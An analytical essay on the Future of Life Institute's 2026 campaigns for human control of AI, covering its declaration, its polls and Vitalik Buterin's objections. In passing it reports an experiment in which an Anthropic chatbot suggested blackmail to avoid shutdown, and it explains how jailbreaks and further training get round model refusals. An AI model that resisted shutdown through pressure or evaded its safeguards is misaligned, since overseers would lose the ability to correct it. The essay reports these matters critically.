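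Signing the Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) commits people to little. Signatories agree only "with the spirit" of its principles, and only FLI's name appears under the preamble about a "race to replace" humans. This helps explain how Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, could sign a text that would prohibit superintelligence and expose some AI executives to legal action.

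Some organisations also explained where they differed. The technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the main US union federation, added a statement on the website *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026). The institute wants stronger bargaining rights, copyright protection and a say for workers in how companies develop AI, and it rejects the idea that adopting AI is inevitable. The Project Liberty Institute, which promotes a more open internet, thought the provisions on liability and competition needed more detail.

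### How many people signed?

The website counts 908 individuals and 313 organisations as signatories. The number of organisations is less impressive than it looks, because the published list includes FLI itself; the Windfall Trust, which FLI helped to start; and Encode, which FLI has funded. It also includes a sports photography website and lists several names twice. But a few signatories, such as the American Federation of Teachers and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, represent very large numbers of people.

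Most of the public signatures come through Ekō, a group that runs online petitions. Ekō's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) invites people to help create "the largest public campaign on AI in history", sets a target of one million names, and promises to deliver the result to policymakers and company executives. The counter on Ekō's *The Human Statement*, an undated page, stood at 340,000. The total may well have passed a million since then. The headline of Scripps News' *Millions back demand for human control of AI as safety debate intensifies* (2026) suggests an even higher number but doesn't give a count of signatures.

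People also signed different texts. One version, *Pro Human Declaration*, asks them to support the declaration and names its five headings. Signers of Ekō's *Say No To Reckless AI* (2026) instead support a future in which AI "serves humanity rather than replacing or diminishing people", and call for accountability and investment in useful technology. The text they endorse does not mention superintelligence. If Ekō adds these signatures together, the total shows broad support for human control of AI, but legislators should not take it to mean that a million people support a prohibition.

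### The Washington assembly and the coalition

On 15 September 2026 FLI held the Pro-Human Assembly in Washington. Several hundred people came, according to the New York Times (cited in Stan, 2026, *Hit the brakes*). Senator Bernie Sanders, a left-wing independent, spoke just before Bannon. *Scoop* (Curi, 2026) lists other speakers from both parties, including the Republican senator Marsha Blackburn and the Democratic congressman Greg Casar. The programme also included the teachers' union leader Randi Weingarten, the Catholic archbishop of San Francisco, the actors Ashley Judd and Joseph Gordon-Levitt, and Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had left Anthropic over safety fears.

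Sanders and Bannon agreed that the AI companies had too much power and that Washington had done too little about it, but they disagreed about almost everything to do with the remedy. Sanders wanted Trump to negotiate a treaty with China's president, Xi Jinping, to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Curi (2026) reports in *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit* that Bannon wanted to "quarantine" the whole industry from China and cut off China's supply of American chips. Bannon also thought Congress was too slow, and he preferred action by the president. Combining the treaty with the quarantine would be very difficult, since China has little reason to sign a treaty with a country trying to shut it out of the technology.

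Senator Elizabeth Warren backed a pause on advanced AI the next day, but the assembly probably did not persuade her. Amodei had published his call for slower progress three days before the assembly, and the heads of other laboratories had supported him. Sanders and Casar had announced their bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence earlier that month. FLI had been asking for a ban on superintelligence for almost a year, so it may have helped make the idea familiar.

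The campaigns did not persuade the politicians who could have acted. House Speaker Mike Johnson had said that a moratorium would let China overtake the United States and that companies should police their own safety, according to NPR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon to share a stage* (2026). Trump blamed "negative forces" for raising the alarm. The main federal proposals that autumn fell some way short of a ban on superintelligence.

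FLI also belongs to a smaller and more conventional alliance, the Pro-Human AI Coalition. Its more than 50 member organisations include the Atlantic Council, a foreign policy think tank, and Oxford's AI Governance Initiative. Aguirre is one of its five co-founders, along with Frank McCourt, the founder of Project Liberty. FLI sits on the steering committee with the Canadian AI institute Mila and the philanthropic group Omidyar. The coalition plans to coordinate policy work, help countries other than the United States and China cooperate, design safer and more open AI systems, and test which messages "move people from concern to action". Its slogan is "Big AI has lobbyists. Humanity has a Coalition", though FLI also has lobbyists.

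### What do the polls show?

FLI has used polls to argue that the public already agrees with it. With the Statement on Superintelligence, it released a national survey in which 64% thought superintelligence should not be developed until scientists agreed it was safe and controllable, 73% wanted robust regulation, and 5% supported the status quo of unregulated development. The press release links to the full results but does not give the sample size or question wording.

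Tegmark's summary was that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". He apparently subtracted the 5% from 100%, which counts people who were undecided or wanted fast development with a few rules as opponents of a race. According to the G20 Interfaith Forum's *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre told an audience in New Orleans that 95% of both Democrats and Republicans wanted AI regulated. If he was using the same poll, he had counted everyone outside the small minority who wanted no regulation as a supporter of regulation. FLI could have made a good case with the 64% and 73% figures.

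FLI disclosed more about how it ran its next poll. The Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026) reports that 1,004 likely voters answered online on 19 and 20 February 2026. FLI weighted the answers by gender, race, education, age, 2024 vote and performance on attention checks, which included questions about fictional politicians. The stated margin of error is 4.7 percentage points. A simple random sample of that size would have a margin of about 3.1 points, so the weighting left the poll roughly as precise as a random sample of 435 people.

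The poll's wording is a bigger problem than its sample. FLI asked people to choose between two descriptions of the future. In the first, AI serves people without replacing them, humans stay in charge, children and relationships are protected, privacy rights are strong, nobody gains too much power, and companies are accountable for harm. In the second, AI moves fast, governments avoid heavy rules, safety comes mainly from engineering and real-world testing, and markets decide what works. Respondents preferred the first by 80% to 10%. But the first description combines half a dozen popular aims and mentions no drawbacks, and a person who wanted strict rules for chatbots but light ones for medical research had no way to say so.

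In another question, 69% agreed that superintelligence should be prohibited until there was scientific consensus that it could be built safely, and 9% disagreed. People tend to agree with statements in polls, and few would want something dangerous built before it was safe. A harder test would have been to ask whether they still wanted a prohibition if China might not join it, or if it delayed new medicines. The increase from 64% to 69% is weak evidence of a trend, because the questions differed and the change is barely larger than the second poll's margin of error.

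| Poll | What people were asked about | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FLI, 2025 | No superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and controllable | 64% in favour |
| FLI, 2025 | The status quo of unregulated development | 5% in favour |
| FLI, February 2026 | Human control and accountability, or fast development with few rules | 80% to 10% |
| FLI, February 2026 | Prohibiting superintelligence until there is consensus that it is safe | 69% agree, 9% disagree |
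| AP-NORC, October 2026 | The speed of AI development | 64% say "too fast" |

The last of these polls came from the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research, which has no campaign to promote. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Bull, 2026) reports a result that matches FLI's 64%, although the question was different. The poll confirms that most Americans are uneasy about the pace of AI, but it does not show that they want a prohibition. By October they had also heard about the Hugging Face break-in and the laboratories' own calls to slow down.

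FLI's claim of support in both parties is more credible than its headline numbers. Among Trump voters, 73% preferred the first description and 14% the second, while 89% of Kamala Harris's voters preferred the first. Loaded wording may have raised support for the first description in both groups, but it alone is unlikely to have produced such a large majority among Trump voters.

### The AI Safety Index

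FLI also pressures companies directly. In its AI Safety Index, outside experts grade the leading AI developers on their safety practices, partly using the companies' answers to a survey. According to FLI's headline for the December 2025 edition, reproduced on Hardin's page, practices fell short of public commitments and the best companies were pulling further ahead. Five leading companies took part in the survey for the first time. FLI has since released a summer 2026 edition.

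The companies answered, which suggests that they care at least a little about their grades, and their answers give outsiders information that might otherwise stay private. But FLI campaigns against some of the companies it grades, and Tallinn has invested in one of them, so how credible the grades are depends on how independent the outside experts are.

### Is it a movement?

FLI's spokesperson, Ben Cumming, said in the Washington Post report reprinted by The Philadelphia Inquirer that AI was "the only issue" on which Bannon, Beck, Sanders and the consumer advocate Ralph Nader were fighting for the same thing. Support from people who usually disagree is the main attraction of a broad coalition. A Republican senator can ignore a group of worried scientists more easily than one that includes the president of the National Association of Evangelicals. Members with different fears can also want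 the same law. A rule that companies must test models before release could protect teenagers from a manipulative chatbot and reduce the risk of a catastrophe, if the tests covered both.

The drawback is that nobody can be sure what the coalition would accept. Many of FLI's allies do not share its worst fears, and a law that protected children and labelled synthetic videos might satisfy them while doing nothing about superintelligence. FLI would then have spent its money on a cause that other groups were already promoting. Merve Hickok, president of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, thought that the money going to opposing camps had polarised the debate and weakened the response to AI's effects on civil rights, though her organisation endorsed the declaration.

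Critics in Silicon Valley and the White House call FLI's work "doomerism" that will slow innovation and help China, according to Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026). Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, blamed the rhetoric of "doomers" for a Molotov cocktail attack on Altman's home. An online account in the alleged attacker's name had posted about a book on superintelligence, but nothing connects the attack with FLI's campaigns. In response to the charge of doomerism, FLI says it is "pro-human", not against technology, and favours AI tools for medicine, energy and education.

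Some of the campaign material is still careless. Ekō states on its petition page that some of the most powerful systems are "explicitly designed to resist being stopped". Models have resisted shutdown in experiments, including one in which an Anthropic chatbot suggested blackmail to avoid it, but that is very different from a company designing them to resist. This sort of exaggeration attracts viewers to online videos. Drew Spartz, a YouTube creator with no reported link to FLI, got 10 million views for a video about the same experiment after replacing "blackmail" in the title with "murder".

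In *"This is What it Means to be Pro-Human" Declares Broad Coalition* (Hardin, 2026), Aguirre called the movement "an immune response" by ordinary Americans. The AP-NORC poll shows that the worry he describes is real, and unions and churches have their own members and money. FLI also announced that it was paying for the advertisements. But it called the meeting in New Orleans, published the declaration, commissioned the polls and organised the assembly, and it depends on the Lightcone Foundation for nearly all its money. It would be more accurate to call the movement a professional campaign that draws on widespread public worry. Buterin, whose gift ultimately paid for most of the campaign, has objected to FLI's direction.

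## Why did Vitalik Buterin distance himself from the institute?

On 13 March 2026 Buterin published a long post on X about his connection with FLI. He wrote that he wanted to correct the record because people often mentioned his donation and linked him to FLI's policy work. According to CryptoPotato's *Vitalik Buterin Distances Himself From FLI’s Push on AI Safety*, he said the gift did not mean he agreed with FLI's current politics. He had already raised his concerns with FLI several times in private. He posted this about a month after FLI launched its Protect What's Human advertising campaign.

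### Buterin's objections

The roadmap that won Buterin over in 2021 covered much more than AI. Since then, he said, FLI had gone through "an internal pivot" and made cultural and political action its main method. He worried that "large-scale coordinated political action with big money pools" could easily have unintended effects. It might provoke a backlash, or solve a problem in a way that was "both authoritarian and fragile", as Bitcoinist's *Vitalik Buterin’s SHIB Gift Backfires?* quotes him.

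Buterin's main example was biological safety. Some laboratory machines can make DNA to order, and AI models can explain how to use it. Buterin said FLI's main approach was to build guards into both so that they would refuse dangerous requests. He called this "very fragile". A user may get around a model's refusals with a prompt, known as a jailbreak, or train the model further until it stops refusing. Further training is easiest with open models.

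Buterin feared that relying entirely on safeguards would give people a reason to ban open-source AI, and then to help one "good-guy" company dominate the world and stop anyone else from catching up. He feared this would make the rest of the world their enemy. He also thought AI safety would lose credibility abroad if people saw it as a bid for dominance by one company or country, according to MEXC's *Vitalik Buterin explains $500M SHIB donation, distances himself from AI safety lobbying* (2026).

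Buterin is right that people can get around guards, but a guard that stops most unskilled attackers still reduces the danger. His objection is strongest against relying on guards alone. The rest of his argument is only partly convincing as a prediction about FLI. FLI has proposed limits on open-source models, so his concern about the first step is fair. But it wants to prohibit superintelligence for every company, and its Pro-Human AI Declaration opposes AI monopolies.

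Buterin's other objection was that governments usually exempt their own national security agencies when they restrict a dangerous technology, although those agencies are often a source of the danger. According to Malwa, Buterin cited leaks from government laboratories as an example. The EU's AI Act has such an exemption, for systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. FLI can point out that its longest campaign, against autonomous weapons, targets armed forces. But that campaign has not produced a ban, which rather supports Buterin's view that they are hard to restrain.

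Buterin did welcome FLI's recent research on how to stop AI from concentrating power, and he was "heartened" by the Pro-Human AI Declaration, which he thought could unite people across political camps and countries. But the declaration came out of the political organising he was worried about, and governments would need considerable power to enforce some of its demands. He called it a good "philosophical path forward", so he may have been endorsing its general outlook and not every demand.

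### What is d/acc?

Buterin's alternative is d/acc, which stands for "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration". The name plays on e/acc, a movement to advance technology as fast as possible. In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) proposed speeding up technologies that make defence easier than attack, as long as they do not give more power to a central authority. These technologies include protection against disease, physical attack, hacking and misinformation.

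He illustrated the idea with an imaginary pandemic in 2042. People carry pocket air testers, which receive an update within a day of scientists identifying the virus. Buildings already filter their air, and any modern medical facility can make a vaccine from public instructions. About 60% of people wear a mask when the tester beeps and stay at home if they are infected. Together with the filters, this means each patient infects fewer than one other person on average, so the outbreak dies out. Nobody has to impose a lockdown or decide which scientists may study viruses.

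Buterin considered what happens if any part of the formula is missing. In his view, spreading technology widely without favouring defence leaves everyone exposed to catastrophe, or to a strongman who offers protection. Central control fails when the central authority is the source of the danger. He thinks slowing technology in general sacrifices too much and rewards whoever cheats, although he concedes that limits on nuclear weapons have worked so far.

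As of March 2026, Buterin had recently allocated about $40 million to this kind of work, much of it for secure hardware, according to MEXC's *Vitalik Buterin Distances Himself From FLI’s AI Strategy* (2026). That is close to the $46.2 million FLI spent in 2025. Air filters and secure chips are useful even if the worst predictions about AI are wrong, and other countries have no reason to feel threatened by them.

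Buterin wrote in 2025 that the most compelling criticism of his approach, d/acc, came from people in AI safety. They said it might work if strong AI were fifty years away, but AGI could arrive in three years and superintelligence three years later. In that case, somebody would also have to slow down the dangerous work, which would mean "powerful regulations that may make powerful people upset".

He responded by explaining which rules he could accept. He preferred legal liability, first for an AI system's users and then for the companies that offer or develop it. He also suggested making the owners of any equipment that an AI hacks liable for the resulting catastrophe, which would give hospitals, laboratories and data centres a strong reason to improve their security. He was less keen on California's SB 1047, which FLI supported. He did not think the bill threatened open source, but its $100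 million threshold already looked out of date because the Chinese company DeepSeek had just trained a leading model for about $6 million.

If liability proved too weak, Buterin wanted a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two at a critical moment. Industrial AI hardware could contain a chip that let it run only if it received weekly signatures from three international bodies, at least one with no military ties. The same signatures would work for every device, so the bodies could not shut down one country's machines and spare another's. This would remove the national security exemption he dislikes, at least for any military that used the same hardware.

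Such a brake would be far more drastic than FLI's pause letter, which left existing models alone. FLI also funds research on similar ideas for AI chips. Governments would have to require these chips, probably by treaty, over the objections of companies and armed forces, and that seems unlikely to happen without a large political campaign. Buterin and FLI therefore disagree less about whether the world may need to stop AI than about what to do before then.

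### Safeguards that do not depend on one company

Buterin again warned against trusting a single "good" company on 28 November 2026, in a reply to Scott Alexander, a blogger he has admired since he was a teenager. They were arguing about "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness" (SURA), the idea that employees who think their AI company is building something that could end the world should resign and tell the media and governments why. Alexander opposed SURA and wanted to keep open a fallback he called Plan C, in which the companies most serious about alignment race ahead, pause when AI is about to become very dangerous, make one system safe, and release it just before less careful rivals catch up.

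Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, replied that Plan C was in practice the same as openly seeking dominance. In both, a group that considers itself good accelerates to reach dangerous AI before the bad guys. He applied a moral test from Alexander's older writing, which is to act in ways that would improve the world if everyone did the same. Plan C fails this test because if several laboratories adopt it, each will see the others as the threat. EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026) adds that he doubted a leading company could stay in control during such a race, or that anyone could count on aligning the system at its end. He claimed only "medium confidence" in his view.

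Pace (2026) quotes part of Alexander's response in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*. Alexander's first choice was a pause that everyone agreed to, including governments, and his second was a pause among the most safety-minded companies. He objected only to making the better side give up alone if bargaining failed. He wrote that war is evil, but that he would not ask good people to desert the Ukrainian army. Pace instead offers the comparison of a militia that plans to overthrow the Mexican government before the drug cartels can, and promises to restore democracy afterwards.

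Pace's comparison fits better because Ukraine is defending itself, whereas an AI company is building the thing it fears. Alexander would still have a point if less careful companies were certain to build it soon anyway. But rivals hurry partly because the leading company does, so it can't treat their speed as fixed.

Buterin wanted public access to models, widely distributed defensive tools, cryptographic checks and cross-border oversight instead of a single trusted company, according to EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026). He also suggested splitting a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, between several jurisdictions so that no organisation held all of them. This would not work for an open model, which anyone can copy whole. He probably meant it for people who think open models are too dangerous, since part of his essay describes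 what he would do if he shared that belief.

On SURA, Buterin has ended up quite close to FLI, which also discourages people from working at the leading laboratories. Their main remaining disagreement is over open models. Buterin sympathises with the laboratories in China and elsewhere that release them, because they weaken the hold of a few closed companies. FLI worries more that nobody can recall a dangerous model after its release.

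### FLI's case for political action

According to Buterin, FLI told him that AGI was advancing rapidly and that the institute had to act aggressively to counter the lobbying budgets of the large AI companies. Malwa's article gives FLI's reasons only as Buterin understood them, because FLI did not immediately answer CoinDesk's request for comment in March.

This is nearly the same argument from short timelines that Buterin had found compelling a year earlier. If FLI is right about the timing, a better air filter or a more secure chip may arrive too late. FLI also faces real opposition, and if it stayed out of politics, legislators would hear mostly from the companies.

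There is little evidence so far of the public backlash Buterin feared. Voters from both parties tell pollsters they are worried about AI, and FLI's coalition is unusually broad. His warning about authoritarian solutions is harder to test because Congress has passed none of the strict laws FLI wants. A future government could abuse a licensing authority that had the power to block models.

### Did FLI change its aims or its methods?

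FLI had campaigned long before Buterin's gift, through open letters, a film about killer drones and work with California legislators. The goals of its 2021 grants programme were also partly political. Buterin could therefore have expected it to do some political and cultural work.

Buterin could hardly have expected FLI to spend so much on communications. Its marketing and communications spending in 2025 was more than ten times what it spent on all outreach and education in 2017. Research seems to receive a smaller share of FLI's money than it once did. Most of the money went to research in the early years, but few of the grants FLI chose to list for 2025 did.

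The balance between risks has changed as well.

| Part of the 2021 roadmap | FLI's main known work since then |
|---|---|
| AI | Lobbying in Brussels and the United States, safety research, and nearly all of the large public campaigns |
| Nuclear weapons | At most about $2.7 million for research on nuclear war by the end of 2024 |
| Biotechnology | Guards in AI models and DNA machines; part of a $1.5 million grant to the Federation of American Scientists |
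| Peace | Work towards a treaty on autonomous weapons |
| Finding out what is true | $8.3 million for the Improve the News Foundation |

FLI still aims to reduce large-scale risks, but it now concentrates more on AI, which was always its first priority. Buterin's word "pivot" describes the change in FLI's methods well, though it understates how political FLI already was.

This analysis leaves out the $180.9 million in 2022 grants with no named recipient. If much of that went to work on pandemics or nuclear war, FLI followed the roadmap far more closely than its visible spending suggests. FLI could strengthen its defence considerably by naming the recipients.

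Malwa exaggerates in the other direction by writing that FLI is "now deploying hundreds of millions of dollars". FLI spent about $80 million from 2023 to 2025, including $6.5 million that it passed to the Lightcone Foundation.

### What may a donor expect?

Buterin has very little legal say in how the institute spends his donation. An unconditional gift to a US charity belongs to the charity, which may spend it on any of its charitable purposes. State attorneys general can act if a charity misuses its assets, but a donor who kept no rights over the gift usually cannot sue over spending he dislikes.

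Under the uniform law on charitable funds that nearly every US state has adopted, what a charity writes when it asks for money can become part of the gift's terms and limit how the charity uses it. FLI's roadmap listed broad goals, which are much too vague to set such a limit, and FLI's accounts record the gift as unrestricted. Buterin might have had an argument if the roadmap had promised to spend fixed shares on biological and nuclear risks.

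Buterin said that donating to an organisation does not entitle the donor to a part in its decisions, according to EtherWorld's *Vitalik Addresses Online Claims About His FLI Donation*. There is a good reason to accept this even when the donor has better judgement than the charity. If Buterin could redirect FLI's campaigns, one cryptocurrency billionaire would have a private say over a group that lobbies governments on AI.

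The moral question is harder because Buterin misjudged the size of the gift so badly. Most donors would ask for more than a roadmap, and perhaps set some conditions, before giving half a billion dollars. He chose to give the tokens without a limit, so he bears some responsibility. Still, FLI knew what it had shown him, and once it saw how much the tokens would bring in, it would have been considerate to ask how he wanted the unexpected money used. It is unclear whether FLI asked.

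Crypto Relief, which received the other half of Buterin's gift, returned $100 million to him for pandemic research, showing that a charity can involve a donor again. FLI had no duty to do the same. But its directors also control Lightcone's endowment, and they could put some of it into pandemic defence without abandoning their campaigns.

FLI should at least be honest with Buterin about how it spent the money and avoid implying that he supports its policies. Its statement that he has no role in its decisions helps. But it also named its research fellowships after him, and their current terms discourage fellows from joining leading AI companies, so people will probably keep associating him with positions he did not choose.
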